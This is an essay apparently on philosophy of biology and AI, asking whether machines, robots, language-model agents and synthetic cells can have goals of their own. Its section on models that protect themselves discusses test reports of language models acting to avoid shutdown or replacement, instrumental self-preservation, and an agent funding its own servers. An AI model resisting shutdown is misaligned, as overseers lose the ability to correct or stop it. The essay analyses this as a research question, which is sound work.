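| Argument | Thermostat | Self-repairing robot | Language-model agent |
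|---|---|---|---|
| A designer set its goal | Applies | Applies | Applies to the task, but less clearly to what the model learned in training |
| Its goal is not its own existence | Applies | Applies to picking orders, but less clearly to repairs | Applies, unless the agent protects itself for its own sake |
| Its parts survive without it | Applies | Applies | Applies: the chips and the file of weights last whether or not the agent runs |
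| It does not make its own constraints | Applies | Does not apply to the joints and the nozzle | Applies to the hardware, although the agent may rewrite some of its code |
| Nothing is at stake for it | Applies | Mostly applies | Applies: people can store it and restart it |

The robot is a problem for the organisational account. Its arm and printer depend on each other, and Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure allows a closed set to rely on constraints outside it, so these two constraints appear to qualify. A consistent theorist should then grant the robot the minimal purpose of keeping its arm and printer working, while picking orders remains the owner's purpose. Mossio and Bich expected that only something nearly as complex as a living cell could have closure. If the robot has it, the definition is easier to satisfy than they thought. They could require a system to make most of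 its constraints, but they would then need to say how many and why that number matters.

Many people will still feel that the robot has no goal of its own, and the argument about stakes helps explain why. The robot's joints wear out through use, so it would last longest if nobody ever turned it on, whereas a bacterium decays if it stops working.

Even this difference has exceptions. Some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years with hardly any metabolism, and clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them a decade later. A frozen embryo is about as inactive as a thermostat that is switched off. Nicholson could fairly reply that the cold stops the embryo's decay as well as its activity, and that once it thaws it must start working again or die. But this reply makes the contrast depend on temperature and on how fast things decay, and computer chips decay too. The remaining difference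 is that activity slows the bacterium's decay and speeds up the robot's.

Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, now thinks that closure is too narrow a basis for purpose because it concentrates on self-production. He proposes to ground purpose also in a living system's capacity to control its internal processes and behaviour so as to maintain itself. This would exclude a robot that only replaced parts on a timetable, but not obviously one that monitored its joints and stopped picking orders when a joint was about to fail.

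### Whether it matters where a goal came from

The organisational account explains a system's purpose by how the system is organised now. If a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, with the same organisation as an ordinary one, both would have the same goal on this account. Having a designer therefore cannot by itself prevent a thing from having a goal of its own.

Nicholson accepts that if synthetic biologists built a self-maintaining cell from scratch, it would act on its own behalf and by its own norms. He did not think anyone had yet done so. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute replaced a cell's genome with a synthetic copy of a natural one, but the rest of the cell came from nature. Mossio and Bich would likewise ascribe a purpose to any non-living system with closure, although they call such closure "highly unlikely".

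Jaeger's position is harder to defend. He uses the organisational account to explain why organisms have goals, but he also denies that a program's goals belong to it because they came from outside. He remarks that nobody told an organism to try to stay alive. Yet he accepts that natural selection often produced the behaviour by which organisms pursue their goals, so he needs a further reason to treat training differently. He has two, that the model does not produce itself and that it has nothing at stake, but the argument from design origin adds nothing to them. People also acquire goals from others, and those goals can still be their own. A woman who became a surgeon because her parents insisted may now want very much to be a good surgeon.

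Soto and Sonnenschein can avoid this difficulty because they define an organism partly by its history. Flames can appear spontaneously, they say, but every organism comes from an earlier one. This requirement gives them a principled reason to exclude machines, but it would also exclude the chemist's bacterium and, more seriously, the first cells on Earth, which did not come from earlier organisms.

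One version of the argument depends on who benefits from a machine, not who made it. Nicholson borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant. An air conditioner's pump circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner work, and that is good for its owner. Nicholson concludes that a machine as a whole has a function but an organism does not, except where people put it to use, as farmers do. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the machine lacks a goal. A thermostat in an abandoned house benefits nobody, but it still has no goal of its own, because nothing is good or bad for it.

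Machine learning also makes it less clear that a designer set the goal at all. Developers choose the training examples and a measure of success, then an automatic procedure adjusts the weights, and the result can surprise the developers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program skilfully avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the right-hand end, where nobody had wanted it to go.

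An autonomy theorist can correctly call this a malfunction by the designers' standard, but that does not describe what the program was competently doing. If reaching the right-hand end was a goal, no designer or user gave it to the program, and it did not come from the program producing itself. It therefore has no obvious place in the division into extrinsic and intrinsic purposes.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, partly because their objectives are fixed in advance, though they do not rule out artificial agency in future. They also compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values others imposed on them. This comparison supports their further claim that AI systems lack full autonomy, but it fits badly with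 the claim that the systems have no real goals, because oppressed people do have goals.

### Whether the criterion excludes machines by definition

García-Valdecasas complained that autopoiesis is too broad, since some chemical reactions seem to qualify. Engineers have the opposite complaint, that the theory excludes machines no matter what they build. Jaeger gives them some grounds for it, because he defines a machine as a mechanism on which an outside agent has imposed a purpose. The claim that machines have imposed purposes is then true by definition and doesn't depend on evidence about actual robots.

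Other theorists' classifications have a similar effect, though they do not define machines in this way. Mossio and Bich would place any non-living system with closure at the edge of biology. Nicholson would count the synthetic cell as a living system, and Jaeger predicts that if artificial general intelligence ever appears, it will come from a biological laboratory. A sceptic may suspect that these writers would no longer call a system a machine once it met the criterion.

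This is a good objection to the slogan that machines have no goals of their own, but not to the criterion. Closure and precariousness are not defined in terms of life, so one can check whether a system's parts maintain one another, and whether they would run down without the whole, before deciding whether to call it alive. The printing robot is a machine, and it meets part of the criterion. One can defensibly claim only that engineers have not yet built anything that meets all of it, and that may change.

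The suspicion of circularity is stronger about the word "goal". Many people would say that a chess program has the goal of winning, because it finds ways to beat very different opponents. An autonomy theorist may reply that the program, unlike a bacterium, does not produce itself. That difference is real, but the theorist is assuming that having a goal depends on it.

Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, founders of cybernetics, argued that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living dog, consistency would require scientists to ascribe the same kind of purpose to both. Nicholson replies that behaviour is good evidence of purpose but does not constitute it. He cites a mechanical duck that the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in the eighteenth century. The duck swallowed grain and later excreted, and it influenced physiologists' debates about digestion. An examination after Vaucanson's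 death showed that the grain never reached the tail, which was filled with fake droppings before each performance.

Vaucanson's duck shows that very different processes can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The duck did not digest its food, because digestion is a particular inner process. An aeroplane, however, really flies even though it doesn't flap its wings. Nicholson's argument requires purpose to depend on a particular inner process, as digestion does, while the cyberneticists' position requires it to be like flight, which different processes can achieve. The example doesn't settle which of them is right, and some accounts of goal-directedness rely on behaviour alone.

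*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces how the comparison with artefacts has framed the whole debate about organisms' purposes, and argues for moving beyond it. One danger of the comparison is that theorists may define life by whatever the machines of their own time lack, and then have to revise the definition when new machines appear. Nicholson himself describes how biologists have likened organisms in turn to clocks, steam engines, chemical factories and computers.

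### Whether closure could exist in software

Jaeger accepts that programmers can imitate self-production. The mathematician John von Neumann designed patterns that copy themselves in a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change by fixed rules. In models by Walter Fontana and Leo Buss, small programs act on other programs and produce new ones, so the rules change as the system runs. A group of such programs could keep producing one another, as the enzymes of a cell do. None of the methods behind current AI systems works this way, as Jaeger points out, but a future system might.

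Jaeger doubts that a simulated cell would have a goal, for two reasons. One is a mathematical argument, going back to Robert Rosen, that no algorithm can completely capture the circular organisation of a living thing. Even if this is correct, a simulated cell could be an imperfect copy of a real one and still have an organisation, and perhaps a goal, of its own.

Jaeger's other reason is that engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many different programs, whereas a cell has no such separation. Its genes specify the order of the amino acids in a protein, but the protein folds into a working shape only in the right chemical surroundings, which other proteins help to maintain. Soto and Sonnenschein go further, inferring that agency is inseparable from its natural material. They note that people can make hammers from various materials, whereas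 living functions depend on specific molecules such as DNA.

This goes beyond their evidence. The fact that familiar organisms depend on DNA and proteins does not show that nothing else could do the same job. Varela's definition of autonomy required processes that generate one another, but they did not have to be processes of physical production.

A better argument starts from what keeps a program in existence. Suppose three programs, A, B and C, continually produce one another, and a rule deletes each copy after a minute. If A stops working, B soon disappears, and then C. But a programmer wrote the deletion rule, and without it the computer's memory would preserve all three programs even if they never ran again. An enzyme, by contrast, decays without anyone arranging it. On this view, the programs depend on one another only because somebody else imposed the rule.

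A defender of software closure can answer that cells did not set the laws of chemistry either, and that A, B and C can no more escape the deletion rule than an enzyme can escape decay. Montévil and Mossio's definition gives this answer some support, since it refers to processes, constraints and time scales but not to molecules. Mossio and Bich more restrictively describe closure as a set of structures that channel a flow of energy and matter. By that standard, the three programs are only a model of closure, because the only real flow of energy is in the computer, which the programs do not maintain. The two sides could agree on every fact about the computer and still disagree about whether the programs have a goal. Deciding between them would require an argument that energy and matter are essential to purpose, and not just to life as biologists know it.

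### Purpose and capability

Jaeger claims that algorithms have no goals of their own, and predicts that this will limit what they can do. He lists seven abilities that he thinks general intelligence requires, and argues that only reasoning, problem solving and part of learning can take the form of an algorithm. He expects people to keep their advantage in setting their own goals, using common sense, dealing with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and seeing a problem in a new way.

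The forecast rests on the idea that an algorithm operates in a "small world", where every problem is already precisely defined, while an organism lives in a large one and must first work out what is relevant. A bacterium, for example, has to tell food from poison. Jaeger and colleagues think an algorithm never faces this kind of problem, because nothing matters to it.

Recent results in mathematics only partly test Jaeger's view that algorithms lack certain abilities. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) that a team of AI agents, guided by a mathematician, had proved one case of a set of predictions in number theory that had been open since the 1980s. Jaeger granted in 2023 that algorithms outperform people at intricate proofs with many steps, and a conjecture is about as well defined as a problem can be. But finding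 a proof may require representing the problem in a new way, an ability he thought algorithms lacked.

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test, made up of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. A player has to act to find out the rules and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

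Jaeger could reply that each game is still a small world because its designers decided what counts as winning. They did, but the player had to work out what they had decided, which is a good example of making an ill-defined problem well defined. If Jaeger's forecast is about performance, these results count heavily against it. But he sometimes seems to mean something else, since he writes of "true" general intelligence beyond mimicry and includes setting one's own goals in the definition. No test score could refute that kind of forecast, but it would only repeat his claim about purpose.

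The results neither strengthen nor weaken the claim about purpose. A program can master an unfamiliar game without maintaining itself, and a bacterium, which on Jaeger's view has a goal of its own, cannot play games. For the same reason, the low scores in March were not evidence that models lacked purposes.

### Responsibility and human goals

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people need to keep human goals in view to decide who is responsible for what an AI system does. One of Popa's examples is an app that monitors a user's mental health. When a message is ambiguous, the app overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to seek help. This is sensible because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, a reason that cannot be found in the software's workings alone.

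Suppose the app wrongly classifies a user as recovered, and the user then relapses. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because nobody can fully predict or control what they will do. Popa thinks the gap appears only if one ignores the goals people built the machine for. The app has failed at the task its designers gave it, and responsibility may lie with them, with the programmers or with the clinicians who considered it suitable for that patient. Popa also considers a toy robot that learns to run around the flat and injures a child. The robot may have achieved its intended goal of entertaining the child, but it violated a safety norm that its designers should have respected.

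Popa allows that AI systems can be agents in a minimal sense and can set goals for themselves, but regards these as sub-goals of those people built in. The program that ran past the coin is a difficult case for this view, since running right did not serve the designers' goal once the coin had moved.

The argument is a good reason not to blame machines for what people did, but it does not show that machines have no goals. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner may be responsible even though the dog has its own goals. Popa also says that if scientists made artificial life forms that reproduced, the scientists' research goals would explain the reproduction. Nicholson would say that such organisms followed their own norms. Both could be right, as Kant's ox keeps its own purposes while it ploughs for the farmer.

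Soto and Sonnenschein raise a related problem when they ask who would judge whether an AI's action had succeeded, the supposed agent or its creator. The creator seems the likelier judge, because a thermostat cannot judge anything, but a bacterium cannot either. Autonomy theorists hold that the conditions of a bacterium's survival set a standard for it even if no one applies it. To exclude AI systems, they have to show that nothing in such a system sets a standard in the same way, not just that the system cannot assess its own success.

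### When a model acts to protect itself

In some tests, language models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. They may do this as a means to finishing a task, since an agent that is trying to fix a payroll program cannot finish if somebody switches it off. AI safety researchers call this an instrumental goal, and have long argued that self-preservation would be useful for almost any task. Autonomy theorists regard self-maintenance as the most basic goal of a living thing, so the behavior might be taken as evidence that a model can have a goal of its own, but the instrumental explanation is simpler.

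Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, analyses instrumental goals using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. Bricks have no tendency of their own to become houses, and the necessity depends entirely on the end the builder has in mind. Fourie holds that the ends of an AI system likewise come from the people who train, deploy and use it. Given such an end, a long enough period and a particular environment, some conditions become necessary for success, and continuing to run may be one of them even if no designer asks for it. The ends can also conflict, because a company may train a model to plan far ahead while a user wants a quick answer.

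Fourie thinks that similar behaviour can also arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables, happens to meet someone who owes him money, and gets it back. Similarly, a model's training, a user's wording and the setting in which the model runs might combine to produce self-protective behaviour that doesn't follow from any goal people gave it. For instance, a model trained on stories about machines that resist their makers might receive a prompt that resembles such a story. Fourie concludes that people should expect to manage instrumental goals, for example by giving systems shorter planning horizons, rather than eliminate them.

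This explains how a model could protect itself without having an intrinsic purpose, but it cannot show that the model has none, because Fourie starts from the premise that an artefact's ends come from outside. The explanation does suggest a way to tell a means from an end. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, points out that if a system does something as a means, it would have done something else had the goal required it. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up memory on a server, and the best way is for the agent to shut itself down. An agent that values staying on only as a means to its tasks should do so, so if it stays on and the task fails, its self-protection was not a means to that task.

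Even then, the agent would not have an intrinsic purpose in the autonomy theorists' sense. Training might have given it a lasting tendency to avoid shutdown, much as training gave the game-playing program a tendency to run to the right. The tendency also has little to do with self-production. A bacterium has to keep working to survive even when nothing threatens it, whereas a file of weights stays as it is without the model doing anything, and the threat to it comes from a person who might delete it.

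It is also unclear what the model would be preserving. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent from the same weights, and ending one destroys only that copy's record of its current task. An agent that resisted shutdown might be protecting that run, the weights, or its chance of finishing the task. Organisms raise puzzles about identity too, but a bacterium's membrane and metabolism at least mark out what it has to maintain.

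Autonomy theorists should be careful, however, about dismissing a model's self-protection because it is only a means. An evolutionary biologist could say that a bacterium's self-maintenance is also only a means, since it helps the bacterium leave descendants. If the theorists set aside evolutionary history for the bacterium, they also have to set aside why people trained the model and judge it by how it is organised now.

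Suppose an agent does paid work online and spends its earnings on the servers it runs on. If the money runs out, the servers delete it, and there is no backup. Its work would help maintain the conditions for its own activity, as swimming does for the bacterium. Jaeger could still object that the agent does not make its servers. But it would have something to lose, and its survival would matter for more than a task a user had given it. Some roboticists have tried to create a similar dependence in physical machines by giving them internal needs that they must meet to keep working.

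## Attempts to build machines with goals of their own

Suppose that a hospital's delivery robot loses charge at a fixed rate and drives to a charger when its battery runs low. If B is its charge in per cent and t is the time in minutes, then:

dB/dt = −0.5 while the robot is away from the charger

dB/dt = +2 while the robot is on the charger

The robot heads for the charger when B falls to a threshold, θ. Starting with a full battery, it gets there after (100 − θ)/0.5 minutes, so with θ at 20 it works for 160 minutes. If the charger is 15 minutes away, the trip uses 7.5 points of charge. The robot arrives with 12.5% and is full again about 44 minutes later. Other thresholds give different results:

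| Threshold θ | Working time before it turns back | Result if the charger is 15 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 minutes | It arrives with 82.5% |
| 20% | 160 minutes | It arrives with 12.5% |
| 5% | 190 minutes | It stops 5 minutes short of the charger |

The designer types θ into the program, but the battery and the corridors limit the choice. A robot that may be 15 minutes from its charger needs a threshold of at least 7.5%. The aim of keeping the robot running comes from the designer. An engineer who wanted to know how far the robot could go on one charge might delete the rule and let it stop in a corridor, and nothing in the robot would make this a worse result than reaching the charger.

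A flat battery also does the robot little harm. Its motors, its charge sensor and the number in its memory are still there, and a porter can plug it in a week later. Lithium batteries deteriorate if they stay empty for long, but the robot doesn't make its own battery.

A cell's nearest equivalent to battery charge is ATP, a small molecule that supplies the energy for most of its work. A bacterium uses ATP to maintain its membrane and to build the enzymes and transporters with which it obtains more ATP. If it goes without ATP for long enough, its proteins decay and its membrane leaks. Adding sugar then doesn't help, because the bacterium has lost the machinery to use it. The lower limit on its ATP therefore follows from how the bacterium maintains itself rather than from a programmer's choice.

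The three things to check in a machine that supposedly has a goal of its own are what it regulates, who chose the acceptable range, and whether failure destroys the parts that do the regulating.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ross Ashby's homeostat is more flexible than the battery robot, because Ashby did not decide how it should correct itself. TIME's *Science* likened the machine to four storage batteries, each with a small magnet above it that swung like a compass needle. Each magnet's position determined the current its unit sent to the others, so pushing one disturbed them all. Depending on the electrical settings, the magnets either returned to the centre or swung to the end of their range.

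When a magnet stayed out of range, a switch gave its unit a new setting. According to Strix Research, each of the four switches had 25 positions, with values from a published table of random numbers, giving the machine 390,625 (25⁴) settings. The units went through their random settings until they reached a combination that let the magnets come to rest (British Library, 2016). Ashby (1948) recorded in *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that the machine worked.

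Ashby called this kind of system ultrastable. Principia Cybernetica Web's *HOMEOSTAT* defines the machine by its stepwise changes of structure, which continue until a critical quantity is back within limits. An aeroplane's autopilot with ordinary feedback corrects a roll to the right by rolling the plane to the left, but if a mechanic has connected it backwards, it makes every roll worse. An ultrastable autopilot would change its own connections until it found some that kept the plane level, provided it found them before the plane crashed.

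Ashby therefore did not choose the homeostat's solution or the order in which it would try the alternatives, but he did choose the problem by fixing the range in which the magnets should stay. He also imagined a mobile homeostat with limits chosen to make it look for bright places. Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, based a wheeled robot on this idea. A different designer could choose limits that made the robot seek the dark. In either case, failure would destroy nothing, because reaching the end of its range does not damage a magnet.

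### Robots with inverted vision

People who wear goggles that distort their vision eventually adapt, although humans did not evolve with such goggles. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo tried to reproduce this adaptation using Ashby's idea. He simulated a robot with a light sensor on each side and a small neural network that controlled its movement. The robot was supposed to approach lights that appeared one after another in different places.

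Di Paolo produced the networks by artificial evolution, in which a program scores many variants and makes altered copies of the best. He selected for robots that approached the lights and whose neurons all kept their firing rates within a moderate range. Whenever a neuron left this range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections.

He then swapped the left and right sensors. At first the robots could no longer find the light, and in most cases this drove some neurons out of range. The connections began to change, and after a long period of failure, robots began to seek the light again. They also recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) stresses that the robots had never met these disruptions during their evolution, and adds that only some of them adapted to the swapped sensors.

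This result is impressive for such a simple mechanism, since nobody had programmed the robots to cope with swapped sensors. But steady firing isn't necessarily connected to finding a light. A network could bring its neurons back into range while the robot kept driving the wrong way. In the robots that recovered, evolution happened to link steady firing to finding the light. The link is closer in a bacterium, because the sugar it finds becomes part of the machinery that found it.

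Di Paolo called his results promising but preliminary, with several questions unsolved. He later argued that robots of this general kind improved on earlier AI but showed that "something fundamental is still missing". Froese and Ziemke say the robots lack a limit that their own activity produces. Di Paolo himself chose the range of firing rates, and a neuron that leaves this range gets new connection strengths but does not break down.

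### Two principles for enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke turned this diagnosis into two design principles:

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
2. The system must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, meaning a limit beyond which it cannot go on.

Di Paolo's robots meet a weak version of the second principle, his notion of adaptivity, with a limit set from outside. They fail the first principle because, like Nicholson's thermostat, they would still exist if they were switched off.

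Froese and Ziemke use an imaginary robot from a paper by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart to show why an artificial agent needs both. The robot moves around on a table, and Bourgine and Stewart count it as cognitive if it keeps moving without falling off. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive as soon as it crossed the middle, although crossing would matter only to the experimenter.

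This is a good objection to the extra rule, but it does not apply to the edge of the table, where a fall could smash the robot whatever the experimenter thought. The robot does not meet the first principle because it played no part in making its own body.

Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI, because an engineer who specifies a robot's parts has already specified its identity. Artificial evolution doesn't avoid this problem, since the program needs ready-made individuals to score. They conclude that a designer should create surroundings in which an agent forms itself, without directly influencing the agent.

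This conclusion goes further than their principle requires, since even a bacterium assembled by a chemist would produce itself from then on. It is more convincing as practical advice, because finding conditions under which such a system forms may be easier than assembling one by hand.

They also expect a practical benefit. The homeostat stabilises the positions of its magnets, but it cannot repair its switches. A system that maintained its whole organisation would also maintain its regulating mechanism, so it should be harder to break. This would be useful to engineers whether or not the system had a purpose of its own.

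De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau are more sceptical in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They treat enactivism as a metaphor for AI and doubt that a machine could have a world of its own. They also complain that most such research neglects how an agent and its environment change each other. They suggest that people should interact with the system while it develops, so that what it learns makes sense to them. That might well produce more useful machines, but it would reintroduce people's purposes.

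### Making machines vulnerable

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overall goal. A small cut does little harm to a metal robot. As Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains, Man and Damasio suggested soft materials with embedded electronic sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut that threatened its insides and start to repair it. They thought such a robot would need something like feelings to guide it and would discover its basic values for itself. To keep it from harming people, they proposed two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy.

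The proposal described a new class of machines but did not report a working one. It addresses the right weakness in earlier robots, since failure would damage the machine itself. But being soft and vulnerable is not enough to give a machine goals, since a balloon is both and has none. The program that organised the repairs could also run on an ordinary chip that a cut to the robot's skin would not damage. For the robot to resemble a cell, damage to its skin would have to impair the system that detects and repairs damage, and the repairs would have to renew that system.

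Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of the idea in software. They criticised earlier "homeostatic" robots, including Di Paolo's, because designers had told them to keep arbitrary quantities within a range, and nothing the robots did affected their own ability to function. Their alternative was a neural network that identifies handwritten digits and whose learning rate depends on the digits it sees. The learning rate is the size of the change that a network makes to itself after each example. Once every 100 images, the network does the following:

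1. It labels the digit in front of it. A label from 5 to 9 gives it the option of raising its learning rate, and a label from 0 to 4 gives it the option of lowering it.
2. It simulates learning from the last 100 images, once with the new rate and once with the old one.
3. It adopts the new rate only if its simulated accuracy is higher.

To make the environment unstable, Man and colleagues repeatedly picked two digits and swapped their labels, so that every 0, for example, now counted as a 9. At the highest rate, they made 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or roughly one every 100 images. With swaps this frequent, a network with a constant learning rate did little better than chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. When the labels stayed the same, the network with the constant learning rate was slightly more accurate. Man and colleagues repeated each test 20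 times and found the same pattern with pictures of clothing.

These measured results don't show that vulnerability caused the improvement. The comparison networks had either a constant learning rate or one that wandered at random. A better test would include a network that used the same simulation to adjust its learning rate but did not have to identify a digit first. Man and colleagues also did not compare their method with standard ones that adjust the size of learning steps automatically.

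The network is also less vulnerable than their description suggests. In the published pseudocode, the effect of a digit depends on the label the network gives it, not on the true label. If the network mistakes a 9 for a 4, it considers a lower learning rate instead of a higher one, and the simulation still protects it from most bad changes. The standard of success is accuracy on labelled images, and the experimenters supplied the labels. A terrible learning rate makes the network perform badly, but its connections do not decay.

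### Mortal agents, synthetic teleology and interoceptive machines

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward that its designer has defined. In a version called homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reward for bringing an internal quantity, such as its energy level, closer to a preferred value. Suppose the preferred energy level is 50 and the agent is at 30. If it eats and rises to 40, it is 10 closer and gets a reward of 10. If it wanders and drops to 25, it gets −5.

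*Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) proposes combining this with a network with memory. Other researchers have made agents curious by rewarding them for finding something new. Horibe and Yoshida hypothesise that an agent that only had to avoid death would become curious anyway, and would form an implicit model of its surroundings, because both would help it survive. They cite other experiments in support, but present no results from the combined design. Unlike autonomy theorists, they call the need to survive an extrinsic motivation and curiosity an intrinsic one.

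As usually trained, such agents are "mortal" only in a limited sense. Death ends one attempt, then the program resets the simulated body and the same network carries on with what it has learned. The network can therefore die thousands of times while learning to avoid death, which no bacterium can do. The designer also chooses the preferred energy level and the level that counts as death.

Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a theoretical article, makes a bolder claim for agents that use language models. Haidemariam describes them as having "synthetic teleology", an engineered capacity to generate and regulate their own goals, and expresses it in a goal-maintenance equation:

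G(t+1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ, E(t))

G is the agent's goal, S is its information about the situation, Δ is the gap between the intended and the actual outcome, and E stands for constraints such as deadlines and safety rules. The function f is the rule the agent uses to update its goal. In Haidemariam's example, an agent's goal is to produce a survey of agentic AI in finance. The agent finds few papers on the subject, which makes Δ large, so it changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI in general, with a subsection on finance.

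Agents do revise their plans like this, and the equation is a reasonable way to describe it. But the equation places no restriction on f, so a thermostat satisfies it with a rule that leaves the goal unchanged. The equation also doesn't explain what makes one revision better than another. If the agent had decided to write a limerick about finance instead, it could have closed the gap completely. The broader survey is better because it is closer to what the person who wanted it would accept.

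Haidemariam calls such systems "autopoietic circuits" but also states that their goal maintenance is not equivalent to biological viability. The second statement is more accurate, because the agent regulates a description of its task, developers and users decide which descriptions are acceptable, and an incoherent goal damages neither the model nor the computer.

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, as in hunger or a racing heart. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews attempts to give machines something similar and proposes a common design. The machine keeps track of quantities such as its energy, temperature and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range. Deviations from these ranges add up to a cost, c, which reduces the reward for its task:

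r = r_task − λc

Suppose that delivering a parcel is worth 10 points to the hospital robot, minus a low-battery penalty of 4 multiplied by λ, and that going to the charger is worth 0. If λ is 1, delivery is worth 6 and the robot should deliver the parcel. If λ is 3, delivery is worth −2 and the robot should recharge first. The designer sets λ, the preferred ranges and the weight of each quantity.

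Candia-Rivera suggests that a design of this kind may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal trouble. Simply subtracting a penalty can't guarantee this. With λ at 3, the robot would again go out on a low battery for a parcel worth 20 points, unless the designer made the penalty rise steeply enough to outweigh any task.

Candia-Rivera says that designers impose the objectives of current systems, that these systems have purposes only in a metaphorical sense, and that they have no real concern for anything. The proposed framework includes measurable requirements, such as keeping internal quantities within bounds despite disturbances, which an engineer could test without settling whether a machine had a purpose.

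### Chemical systems and synthetic cells

None of these machines makes the parts that regulate it. Chemical systems are the most direct way to try to build one that does. De Loor and colleagues illustrate the simplest theoretical design, in which a membrane encloses a catalyst that cannot escape. Raw material passes through the membrane, and the catalyst turns it into pieces that fill any holes in the membrane. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated such a cell in 1974, and a later version could move under the influence of a flow of raw material. Froese and Ziemke distinguish these models from "wet" artificial life, which uses actual chemicals.

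In 1994 Peter Walde, Pier Luigi Luisi and colleagues added an oily substance to vesicles, microscopic bubbles with a membrane of fatty acid. The substance broke down into more fatty acid, and did so faster where there were already vesicles. The number of vesicles increased as a result. Luisi's group later added a second reaction that destroyed the fatty acid. Depending on the balance between the two reactions, the vesicles multiplied, held steady or disappeared.

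Here failure does destroy the structure that the system maintains, because a membrane that stops gaining fatty acid vanishes, along with its effect on the reaction. But the membrane is the only constraint that the vesicle produces, so on Mossio and Bich's account the vesicle is more like a candle flame than a cell. The experimenters also had to add the chemical that threatened the vesicle. In 2025 Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard reported vesicles that formed and reproduced from simple synthetic molecules under green light, so the membrane need not be made of a substance found in organisms.

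Other groups assemble synthetic cells from parts of real ones. In 2001 Yoshihiro Shimizu, Takuya Ueda and colleagues made a solution that produces proteins from DNA. It contains ribosomes, more than 30 purified proteins and small molecules. None of these components is alive, although bacteria produced the ribosomes and proteins.

*A partially self-regenerating synthetic cell* (2020), by Barbora Lavickova, Nadanai Laohakunakorn and Sebastian Maerkl, describes an experiment with this solution in tiny reactors that regularly replaced part of the contents. They began with every protein the reaction needed, then stopped supplying some of the essential ones. The solution made replacements from the genes for these proteins and kept working for more than a day. When they washed out the genes, production died away. Some of the proteins that direct protein production thus depend on it for their own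 replacement, which is the kind of mutual dependence that closure requires.

Researchers have also demonstrated other parts of the cycle of enzyme, membrane and transporter used earlier as a model of closure. In 2004 Vincent Noireaux and Albert Libchaber made vesicles that produced a pore-forming protein. The pores let in nutrients, and protein production lasted days instead of hours. In 2020 Christophe Danelon's group made vesicles that produced enzymes from genes, and the enzymes made small amounts of membrane lipids. In 2025 a Japanese team produced new ribosomes from their genes in a test tube, using existing ribosomes to start the process.

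None of these experiments achieves closure. Combining the processes in one vesicle would be difficult because each draws on the same limited supply of energy and ribosomes, and the vesicle would also have to copy its genes. By 2026, researchers had shown that much of what closure requires is chemically possible outside a living cell, but only in separate experiments.

Closure alone would not satisfy enactivists either. The self-regenerating solution makes some of its own parts, which the battery robot does not, but unlike the robot it does not respond to shortages. If one protein runs low, the experimenters have to adjust the proportions of the genes. A bacterium that runs short of an amino acid can switch on the genes for the enzymes that make it. On Di Paolo's account, a synthetic cell would need similar control before a shortage could count as going badly for the cell while it still existed.

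## Hybrid systems: engineered organisms, living tissue in machines, people with devices

Instead of building a self-maintaining system from chemicals, researchers can alter a living cell, put living tissue into a machine, or attach a device to a person. Each of these hybrid systems has a living part with its own means of maintaining itself, and a maker who wants the whole system to do something. To work out whose purpose the system serves, one can ask which parts maintain which, whose existence is at stake, who set the goal, and where the system's boundary lies.

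### Cells with a minimal genome

The bacterium that received a synthetic genome at the J. Craig Venter Institute in 2010 had 901 genes. Researchers there then tried to find out how many it could do without. They disrupted genes at random, saw which disruptions the cells survived, and built shorter and shorter genomes. In 2016 they produced JCVI-syn3.0, which had 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. Nobody knew what 149 of those genes did. JCVI-syn3.0 doubled about every three hours, compared with every hour for the 2010 bacterium.

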